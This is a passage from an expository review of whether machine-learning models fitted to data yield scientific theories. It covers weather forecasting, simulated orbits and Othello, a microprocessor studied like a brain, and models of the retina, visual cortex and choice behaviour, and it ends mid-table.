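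In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the physics-based European model with GraphCast and other learned models on temperatures and winds that broke the records set during the training years. The European model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast times. The learned models tended to predict temperatures that were too mild, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Scoring only the days with records could unfairly favour a model that predicts extremes too often, but this bias does not explain the result, because the learned models also predicted too few records overall.

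Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more directly by controlling a learned model's training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then tested both on later storms of Category 5, the strongest class, with sustained winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour. The version trained without the stronger cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this failure, because the two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather around the world.

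The team also removed strong storms from the training data for one ocean basin at a time. The resulting models still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, evidently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. FourCastNet could therefore generalize from one basin to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones. The equations of a physics-based model relate wind to pressure in the same way in weak and strong storms, so its builders do not need examples of every strength.

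A later study by Sun's group found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024 a storm over Dubai brought about twice as much rain as any storm in GraphCast's training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. The team traced this success to comparable or heavier storms elsewhere in its global training data and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

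### The direct-fit argument

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, use this observation to defend the data-first method. They distinguish interpolation, predicting cases that lie among those already sampled, from extrapolation, predicting cases beyond them. Scientists have usually valued extrapolation more, because controlled experiments sample so few conditions that interpolating between them is of little use. But a sample that covers nearly everything an animal will meet leaves very little to extrapolate to. Hasson and colleagues believe that brains, like evolution, work this way, by fitting an enormous number of parameters to experience without finding the underlying rules.

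Hasson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network of about 180,000 weights, which they trained on points from a sine wave with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range as well as the sine formula did, but predicted poorly outside it. Their practical example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million photographs of eight million people. On common tests, it recognises people who were not in the training set with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. They expect that it would have had trouble with East Asian faces if the engineers had left them out of the training set, as people do with kinds of faces they have seldom seen.

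Theories can also fail outside the range of the data that supported them. The sine formula works outside the sampled range only if the wave continues in the same way, and nothing in the sample guarantees that it will. Newton's law of gravitation failed for Mercury's orbit, and the fitted cloud formulas in a weather model may fail in a warmer climate. Hasson and colleagues suspect that much of the world has no simple rule that holds everywhere. If they are right, a theorist who extrapolates from a few tidy experiments will also fail. They also accept that current networks fall short on some higher-level tasks.

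The argument is sound for cases within the sample, but it gives no way to tell whether the sample is wide enough. Some of the experiments described above show that adding the wrong kind of variety does not help. One of Golan and colleagues' digit networks was trained on many non-digit images, but it still classified patterns as digits when people saw no meaning in them. After Ren and Bashivan refitted their model to the abstract patterns, it predicted responses to patterns better but was almost useless for images of objects.

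Feather and colleagues tested several ways of adding variety to a network's training images. Training on pictures with altered textures did not make the network's metamers easier for people to recognise. Adding small random changes to the images did not help much either. Changes of the same size helped considerably when they were designed to mislead the network, although people still could not recognise many of the metamers from late stages.

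Researchers can add the right examples more easily when they know what is missing. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) describes experiments on models that use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person saw. The researchers left one concept out of the training data, then added artificial scans for images of that concept, and the reconstructions of it improved. They knew what to add because they had removed the concept themselves. A common way of scoring reconstructions would not have revealed the gap, because it can give results above chance even when the missing concept does not appear in the picture.

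Nobody can sample every combination of conditions. Ten independent properties of an image with five levels each give almost ten million combinations, over a thousand times the number of photographs in Madan and colleagues' data set. A model's predictions for most combinations therefore depend on its inductive bias. Oh and Gobet suspect that more kinds of experiment would improve their models more than extra participants did, but they have not tested this.

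Wider sampling can work even when nobody knows which conditions to vary. Nobody planned for the Dubai storm, and Wang and colleagues did not include striped patches in their videos, but in both cases the natural data already varied enough in the ways that mattered. This is less likely for conditions that are rare or have never occurred, so researchers need some idea of what to add. For instance, training examples of a storm stronger than any on record would have to come from a physics-based simulation.

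## Trials on systems whose workings are already known

A researcher who fits a model to a brain can test it on new stimuli but cannot compare its workings with the brain's, because nobody knows how the brain works. Several teams have therefore tried data-first methods on systems that people already understand, such as planets, a board game and a computer chip. They analyse records of the system as if they did not know the theory, then look for the theory in the result.

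### Simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn something like Newton's theory. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

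The network's orbit predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

To find out what these predictions were based on, the team developed a test called the inductive bias probe. No learning method suits every possible function, so the way a trained network extends a few examples shows which functions it tends to learn. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on its present state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made up 100 new quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. For each quantity, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network, training it a little further on 100 examples. They then compared its predictions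 for other orbits with those of a simple model that was given the true state.

A network that based its answers on an orbit's state would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for such orbits, and it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

The team also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its star. They first gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to match a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. Each sample gave a different formula, and none made physical sense. Two of them were

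F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

where m₁ is one of the two masses and r is the distance. As a control, the team used a simple method that received the true state and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples, so neither the search program nor a shortage of examples explains the transformer's failure.

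The force depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's own orbit, so the network may have been unable to infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same within an orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which affect each other's paths. It led to the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although it correctly makes the force weaken with distance.

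Three language models available in 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. The team gave them 450 positions from an orbit, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions. The team then asked for the missing values without mentioning forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text had included plenty of physics.

### Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on a 64-square board. They trained several types of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. The networks never received a picture of the board, but the move they ranked first was almost always legal. The board determines which moves are legal, so the networks might have learned to keep track of it.

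For the probe, the team assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples. One score measured how consistently a network gave the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same board. Another measured how well it separated lists that lead to different boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that had never trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board.

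The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the network often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. This fits the training task, because a transformer receives the whole list of moves again at each step. It only needs to compute the current legal moves and doesn't need to store the board.

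Training on the games still helped with other tasks. When the team fine-tuned networks to identify which colour had more tiles, the transformer trained on games was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without that training. It had learned something about the game that carried over to a new question, even though it did not base everything else on the board.

### Memories of two and a hundred positions

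In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network had not learned Newton's theory and changed three features of its design and training.

The first problem was how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used the bin numbers as tokens. At the start of training, a network's representations of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, so it has to learn their order from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the original network and found that its internal code for the bins matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. The points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this inaccurately cannot accurately calculate distances, on which the force depends.

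In a simpler experiment with waves, the team found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Each doubling of the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

One solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu's team traced the poor results to accumulating errors. To predict far ahead, a network must use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors soon sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. The team therefore also added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that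 used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

The third change was to the network's memory, meaning the number of past positions it could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's theory gives approximately

next position ≈ 2·(present position) − (previous position) + a·Δt².

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at the same speed. The last term adds the effect of the star's gravity, where a is the acceleration. In the units of this experiment, a planet at distance 1 accelerates towards the star at 1, so with a time step of 0.2, gravity shifts its next position by 0.04. A network that receives only two positions has to estimate this shift, which is proportional to the force, to predict accurately. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

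To find out which calculation a network used, the team looked for weighted sums of its internal activity that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse, a method called linear probing.

| Positions in memory | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long memory also predicted better over long periods. Errors in two positions can badly distort an estimate of the planet's velocity, but they largely average out over 100 positions. A researcher who chose between the networks by their prediction scores would have kept the one with Kepler's theory, which is less general than Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would do better on radically new cases. Their evidence does not establish this, because every orbit in the experiment was an ellipse around a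 star of the same mass.

It is debatable how much of Newton's theory the team put in by choosing a short memory. A limit of two positions is a much weaker assumption than the law of gravity, since it involves no stars or distances and many other physical theories share it. But the team chose two because they knew that Newton's equation involves acceleration and nothing more complicated. Researchers without that knowledge would have had to try different lengths, and if they had gone by prediction scores, they would have moved towards a long memory. They might still have preferred the shortest memory that worked reasonably well because they wanted a simple theory, but that preference would have come from them and not from the data.

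### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that the network had learned about forces and that fine-tuning destroyed this information. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from it. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When the team fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the force calculation had taken place in the network.

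The team compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The later layers had lost some information about the planet's speed and distance but kept information about mass. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and the team argues that such narrow data allowed the network to discard information it would need elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had poorly predicted a simulated explosion of a star. As expected, a linear probe for the energy was wrong by 140 percent on average. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent because it taught the networks to predict the energy during the test.

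These are good reasons for caution about fine-tuning, but they do not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The narrow range of stars cannot explain the five senseless formulas, because they came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars. The figure of 0.91 is also somewhat inflated, because the team picked the layer that did best on the test orbits. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a formula that contained 1/r², but the formula also had a leftover term and did not multiply the two masses as Newton's law does.

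The two results are compatible if the network contained information about the force but did not rely on it when it learned a new task. A scientist could use such a network to extract a theory, but would have to know to look for the force.

### Building in the laws of motion

An earlier team had recovered the law of gravity from real observations by putting more theory into the network. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculated a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. By design, the two forces in a pair were always equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. The network then calculated

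acceleration of a body = (sum of the forces on it)/v,

where v is an adjustable number for each body. Newton's second law says that acceleration is force divided by mass, so v plays the role of the mass. The team did not tell the network any of the masses. Training adjusted them together with the forces until the accelerations matched the observations.

The team then used symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculated forces. The program tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When the team replaced that part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1 to 1.6 percent. The mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as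 Saturn's small moon Phoebe, because a body's mass cancels out of the equation for its own motion.

Lemos and colleagues started with a large part of the theory. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, add up and produce accelerations, and used the data only to find how the force depends on mass and distance. They acknowledge these assumptions and write that nobody can discover a new theory without some. Newton also had his laws of motion when he worked out the law of gravitation. Krioukov pointed out that brain researchers lack such a starting point.

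### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The methods that neuroscientists already use can be tested in the same way. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about how his colleagues would study a radio. They would get a hundred radios, cut one transistor out of each, and report that the radios now buzzed, whereas an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram.

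Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of this experiment on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor chip in the Apple I. Other people had photographed the chip and worked out its complete wiring, so the researchers could read the state of every transistor in the simulation. They recorded the chip as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which took the place of an animal's behaviour.

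Researchers disabled the transistors in a microprocessor that ran video games, one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all the games from starting. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. Such a transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two numbers, but a neuroscientist might call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor because only that game needed it.

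Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors, like some cells in the visual system, were most active at particular levels of screen brightness, but these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The researchers also tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. This test correctly identified the influence of the registers, which store numbers, on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in one of the games it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

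The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but they do not explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, which is what engineering students learn.

The chip was in some ways easier to study than a brain, because it had no randomness and Jonas and Kording could record everything. But they tested only its behaviour while starting three games, and they applied the methods without much thought about what the chip might be doing. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The study is therefore good evidence that complete records and standard analyses are not enough to understand a system, but weaker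 evidence against carefully designed experiments, which they did not try.

### Choosing among known networks

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain activity, and treat the top-ranked network as the best account of the brain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether this ranking identifies the right network when it is among the candidates. The study used an artificial network as the target in place of a brain, and scored six network designs on how well they predicted the target's activity. One candidate had the same design as the target, but in nearly every case its training had started from different random weights. The study recorded 3,000 units from each layer of the target, without noise.

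With the usual weighted-sum method, the correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several. One target, ResNet18, passes signals in one direction only, yet the best match for some of its layers was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who got the same scores from a brain area might have concluded that it relied on feedback.

A second method compares which pairs of images produce similar patterns of activity in the two networks. It identified the correct design for every layer the team tested, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high. Both methods did worse when the team removed the exact design from the candidates and tried only to determine whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. For many layers, neither kind of candidate scored significantly higher.

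The scores for real brains are even harder to interpret because networks with very different designs score nearly the same for most visual areas. Han and colleagues also point out that AlexNet, the older vision network, predicts brain activity about as well as it predicts the activity of another AlexNet, so even a correct design might not score noticeably higher than the others.

The scores became more reliable when the team used realistic images or recorded more units. But laboratories usually record only a few hundred of the many millions of cells in the visual cortex. The team roughly estimates that equivalent coverage of an artificial network would be 1 to 200 units per layer, far fewer than the 3,000 in the test. The team recommends checking a model's design separately against the brain's anatomy, and choosing images to which different designs should respond differently.

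### A simulated zebrafish

The trial closest to real brain modelling uses a simulated zebrafish larva. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) recorded the activity of 36 units in a circuit that makes the fish turn to follow moving stripes. The circuit's design comes from experiments on real fish. The simulated fish saw four combinations of moving stripes. The team used three to fit and test the models and kept the fourth as an unfamiliar case.

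The team had a language model write and improve hundreds of programs that predicted the activity. On new recordings with familiar stripes, the best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions were much worse with the fourth combination. Its mechanism was also wrong. In the real circuit, one group of cells takes its input from an earlier group, but the program made little use of that input and relied on nonexistent connections within the later group.

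The team then repeated the search, this time giving the language model a description of how the circuit was organised and which cells connect to which, but not how strong the connections were or whether they excited or inhibited the next cell. The best program from this search also worked well with the unfamiliar stripes. It correctly identified whether each of the main connections was excitatory or inhibitory, and its error in estimating how the cells influence one another was more than 30 times smaller than before.

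Wiring information is a different kind of assumption from Newton's laws of motion, because researchers can map a brain's connections with an electron microscope without a theory of what the brain computes. Jonas and Kording also had a complete wiring diagram, but analysing it did not get them far. The zebrafish team got much more from the wiring by using it to rule out models that would otherwise have fitted the activity.

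When the team gave the true circuit past activity but no visual input, the circuit predicted future activity worse than a rule that assumed average activity. Without input, the circuit settles into a resting state, while the real fish keeps responding to the stripes. A competition to predict brain activity from past activity alone could therefore rank the correct mechanism below simply guessing the average.

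### From known systems to brains

These trials used small systems, and most had cleaner data than any brain recording. The zebrafish circuit has 36 units, and Lueckmann and colleagues could observe all of them without noise. A real brain has many cells that nobody records and many inputs that nobody controls. A method that recovers the mechanism in such a simulation may still fail on an animal.

The failures are more relevant to brains than the successes. A network can predict orbits almost perfectly without relying on Newton's theory, so a brain model's high prediction score does not show that it has the right theory. But the failures do not show that the data-first method can never produce a theory. Liu and colleagues changed the outcome with a few general adjustments, and a network trained on many different tasks might need more general principles than one that only predicts positions.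 Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, although they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains.

The final check is the hardest part to transfer to intelligence. In every trial, the researchers knew what they were looking for, such as a force, a board or a connection, but nobody knows the corresponding quantities for intelligence. Neuroscientists have a few candidates for particular abilities, such as the prediction error in dopamine cells and the direction on the fly's ring, but theorists had described both before anyone identified them in the brain.

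Without such a description, researchers have little guidance on what to look for with a linear probe. The network with a memory of 100 positions contained accurate information about the ellipse and rougher information about the force. A researcher who knew no physics would have had no reason to look for either, and might have found many other quantities that matched the network's activity equally well. According to Liu and colleagues, a fully automatic physicist would need another program to search inside the network for simple relationships without being told which quantities matter.

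## Theories extracted from fitted models

Neuroscientists and psychologists have begun to look for simple principles in models fitted to data from real animals and people. They simplify a fitted model and treat the result as a claim about the brain. In the trials on known systems, researchers could compare such a claim with the truth. To test a claim about the brain, they have to run a new experiment, and often they have not yet done so.

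### Images designed to excite a cell

Researchers can use a fitted model to design stimuli for a new experiment. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues looked for the image that most excites a given cell in a mouse's primary visual cortex. Because there are too many possible images to test them all on the animal, the team showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice, recorded more than 2,000 cells per mouse, and trained a network overnight to predict the responses. The network reached about 78 percent of the best achievable score. For 150 well-predicted cells in each mouse, the team started with a random image and adjusted its pixels until the predicted response stopped rising. Over the next few days, they showed the finished images to the same cells.

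Textbooks describe cells in this area as edge detectors. The usual stimulus for an edge detector is a Gabor patch, a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out at the sides. Many of the designed images instead contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The team compared the designed images with several alternatives, and tested all but one of the alternatives in a single mouse.

| Alternative image | Cells that responded more to the designed image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
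|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did a similar experiment on monkey V4, an intermediate visual area. Their images raised activity at the chosen recording sites about 40 percent above the level natural images produced. They also tried to excite one site while keeping others quiet. This worked better than any earlier method, even for sites that respond to overlapping parts of the scene, but control was imperfect.

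These were demanding tests of prediction because the designed images look unlike the photographs used for fitting. A model that had learned only accidental patterns would have produced images with no special effect on the cells. The mouse experiment also counts against the standard "energy" model of these cells, in which the best possible stimulus is a Gabor patch. Most of the cells tested responded more strongly to other images.

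But the most exciting image does not reveal how a cell computes its response. Suppose a cell responds to corners, and h and v are the strengths of a horizontal and a vertical edge, each between 0 and 1. One circuit might multiply them, giving h·v. Another might add them and subtract a threshold, giving max(0, h + v − 1). Both responses peak at 1 when the edges are at full strength, so the circuits have the same most exciting image. With both edges at half strength, the first circuit gives 0.25 and the second gives 0. An experimenter would have to show the cell weaker corners to tell these circuits apart, and other circuits might still produce the same responses to those corners.

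*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) reports using a fitted model to find cells in the mouse retina that detect a colour contrast. It similarly treats the search for exciting stimuli as a way to find out what a cell encodes, and leaves how the cell does so to targeted experiments on the circuit. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, researchers at Stanford and Göttingen have since used digital twins to find cells in the mouse visual cortex whose receptive fields have two parts, one responding to finer patterns than the other.

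Researchers disagree about whether neuroscience is ready for experiments built around models. *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll at a 2022 conference session. The speakers mostly rejected the suggestion that the field is still in its "dark ages" and needs more basic exploration before anyone collects data for such models. The audience was more inclined to agree, although only 35 audience members voted.

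### Reducing a model of the retina

Researchers have to look inside a fitted model to get a mechanism from it. The retina is a good place to start because physiologists already know much of its circuitry. Light receptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way, mostly by inhibition. ON cells respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells when it gets dimmer.

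In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues started with a three-layer network fitted to the responses of a salamander's ganglion cells to natural scenes. The first layer has 10,368 units, with eight types each repeated at 36 × 36 positions. They wanted to know how much each unit contributed to a given response.

A small example shows their method. Suppose a ganglion cell receives inputs a and b and responds with max(0, a − b − 1). A stimulus produces a = 4 and b = 1, so the response is 2. Now imagine raising the stimulus gradually from nothing to full strength. Until it reaches a third of its strength, the cell gives no response and the inputs have no effect. After that they have their full effect, so on average each has two thirds of it. Their contributions are

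4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 and −1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.67,

and these add up to the response of 2. The method always accounts for the whole response in this way, even though the cell is not linear.

The team next used the simplicity of laboratory stimuli to reduce the number of contributions they had to compare. A flash lights the whole retina evenly, so all units of one type have the same activity, and the team could add up their contributions, leaving eight numbers instead of 10,368. A moving bar looks the same all along its length, which left 8 × 36 = 288. The team then kept only the types with large contributions and built a small circuit from them.

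One test concerned the latency of ganglion cells, which respond sooner to a large change in brightness than to a small one. In the reduced circuit, a drop in brightness first causes fast excitation through an OFF pathway and then inhibition through a slower ON pathway. A larger drop strengthens the late inhibition, which cuts off the end of the response and makes it peak earlier. Physiologists had already proposed this mechanism. The reduced circuits were also broadly consistent with existing theories of how the retina anticipates the position of a moving bar and why it responds strongly when the bar reverses.

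*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) compared units inside such networks with real cells. The team used recordings of 43 bipolar and amacrine cells from other retinas, made while those retinas were shown a flickering checkerboard. For each cell, they looked for the most similar of the network's 16 types of unit, eight in each of its first two layers. That unit typically matched the cell about as well as the most similar other recorded cell did. The team had fitted the networks only to the retina's output, so this is much better evidence about mechanism than a high prediction score. But cells with similar activity can have different connections, and the team does not claim that each layer corresponds to one kind of cell.

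The choice of training images mattered a great deal, because researchers can extract a mechanism from a model only if the recordings used to fit it engaged that mechanism. Networks fitted to natural scenes reproduced many effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, while networks fitted to random flicker missed some of them. Even the natural-scene networks at first failed to distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole image, as when the eye moves, because the training images had jittered as a whole, with no separately moving objects. They learned to do so when the team trained them on responses to films of swimming fish.

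Maheswaranathan and colleagues also revised the account of latency. In their analysis, stronger inhibition made the response earlier within both the ON and OFF pathways, as well as through the difference in timing between them. This seemed to contradict earlier drug experiments, but when the team reexamined the published results, they found that OFF responses still came earlier for stronger stimuli when a drug had blocked the ON pathway. The new account fits those results better than the old theory does.

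The revision also makes the earlier success less impressive. Tanaka and colleagues had taken their results' agreement with the accepted theory as a sign that the method works, but the later analysis of the same kind of network implies that theory was incomplete.

### The response to a missing flash

The new claims are harder to judge than the familiar ones. When a regular series of flashes reaches the retina and one is missing, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time they would have responded to it. The flashes are about 83 milliseconds apart at 12 a second and about 167 milliseconds apart at 6 a second. The delay between the last flash and the burst is therefore about 83 milliseconds longer in the slower series, so it depends on the rhythm of the earlier flashes.

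Neither of the two existing theories explained this well. In one, bipolar cells oscillate and adjust to the rhythm of the flashes, but recordings suggest that they do not. The other, which combines an ON and an OFF pathway, correctly shifts the start of the burst but not its peak.

Tanaka and colleagues extracted a circuit with one OFF and two ON pathways. The OFF pathway produces the small responses to the flashes themselves, and the ON pathways produce the burst. One ON pathway responds early and has a long memory, so it adds up several flashes if they come quickly. The other responds late and only to the last flash. Rapid flashes therefore strengthen the early part of the burst and make it peak earlier, a shift that no previous theory had produced.

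In the later study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues extracted a circuit with two OFF pathways and one ON pathway. Both teams offered their circuit as a hypothesis for experimenters to test. In both circuits, the timing depends on a changing balance between pathways with different speeds, but the cells involved are different. Tanaka and colleagues had suggested that such reduced circuits might come out the same however one builds and trains the network. The two published circuits differ, although Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the networks' individual units were highly reproducible from one training run to another.

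Experiments have since pointed to another mechanism. Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, blocked inhibition and found that the burst no longer kept a constant delay after the missing flash. They attribute the timing to inhibitory synapses that weaken with repeated use. Such synapses would inhibit less after rapid flashes than after slow ones, so if inhibition delays the burst, the burst would come sooner after rapid flashes, as it does. According to a review of amacrine cells, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* (2025), the inhibition comes from cells that release glycine, but nobody has yet identified which ones.

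The extracted circuits may well still contribute to the burst, since earlier drug experiments suggest that it requires ON bipolar cells. But the strength of each connection in the fitted networks is fixed once training ends. The networks could therefore imitate the effect of a weakening synapse only by other means, and no method of simplifying them would have found such a synapse.

### Smaller models of the visual cortex

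Researchers have also tried to make the whole model smaller instead of analysing its response to one stimulus at a time. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) modelled cells in area V4 of macaque monkeys. They alternated between collecting data and training the model, and used the model to choose the next images. According to the preprint, Cowley (2023), the resulting model's predictions were about 50 percent more accurate than those of standard networks trained on other tasks.

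The full model had 60 million parameters. The team then found compact models of individual cells that were about as accurate with 5,000 times fewer parameters, or about 12,000 each. Part of the reduction may come from modelling one cell at a time. The compact models use similar filters in their early stages, but each combines the results differently, which determines what the cell responds to. The team derived a circuit from a model of a dot-detecting cell that could explain the real cell's behaviour, but has left testing it to future experiments.

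A similar simplification works in the primary visual cortex. Du reports in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* that small models explained 70 percent of the variation in the cells' responses, and that two layers of filters were enough for both mice and monkeys.

These results suggest that a fitted model can be much smaller and still predict a single cell, but they do not show that the smaller model has kept the right parts. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns of "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified version of a network summarises its behaviour well on familiar data but fails on new kinds of data. A compact model therefore needs its own tests on unfamiliar images, even if the large model has already passed them. Even 12,000 parameters are far too many for a person to keep in mind, so the team had to analyse the compact models further before it could state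 a mechanism.

### Short models of choices

Models of behaviour can be much smaller. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted networks of only one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted choices better than psychologists' models did, and about as well as much larger networks.

With so few variables, the researchers could plot everything a network does. If learning follows prediction errors, as in the theory of dopamine, a reward of 1 changes the value v of an option by

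change in v = η·(1 − v),

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.2, a value of 0.5 rises by 0.1 and a value of 0.9 by only 0.02. On a graph of the change against the current value, the theory gives a straight line. Some of the fitted networks gave other curves, as if the learning rate itself depended on how strongly the animal already preferred an option. A psychologist can write such a curve down as a new rule.

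The team drew these rules from data that other laboratories had already collected, so the rules are still hypotheses. The number of variables may also be low because the tasks are simple, and most involve only a few options.

Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short computer programs that predict the next choice. They fitted these programs, rather than a neural network, to the data and had the language model improve on the best ones. For each species they studied (humans, rats and fruit flies), the search found a program that predicted choices better than the best model researchers had designed. Oh and Gobet describe a related system, GeCCo, whose programs did as well as Centaur or better.

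A program like this is a hypothesis that anyone can read, but it can still be wrong. In the simulated zebrafish, a program found in much the same way predicted familiar cases very accurately while relying on connections that did not exist. A psychologist cannot look inside a person to check for the equivalent mistake, and so would need a task in which the new program and its best rival predict different choices.

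### Finding where a theory fails

A fitted model can also help repair a theory even if no one examines how the model works. In 2020 the psychologists Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed a method called scientific regret minimisation. Researchers usually improve a theory by looking at the cases it predicts worst, but each answer in an experiment is partly due to chance, so many of those cases are only noise. With enough data, a flexible network can estimate what people tend to do in a case better than the few answers recorded for it, so the researchers compare the theory's predictions with the network's instead of with the recorded answers.

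Suppose ten people face each of two problems and choose option A or option B. The table gives the share who choose A.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory's prediction | 70% | 60% |
| Fitted network's prediction | 50% | 60% |
| Ten people's actual choices | 60% | 30% |
| Gap between theory and people | 10 points | 30 points |
| Gap between theory and network | 20 points | 0 points |

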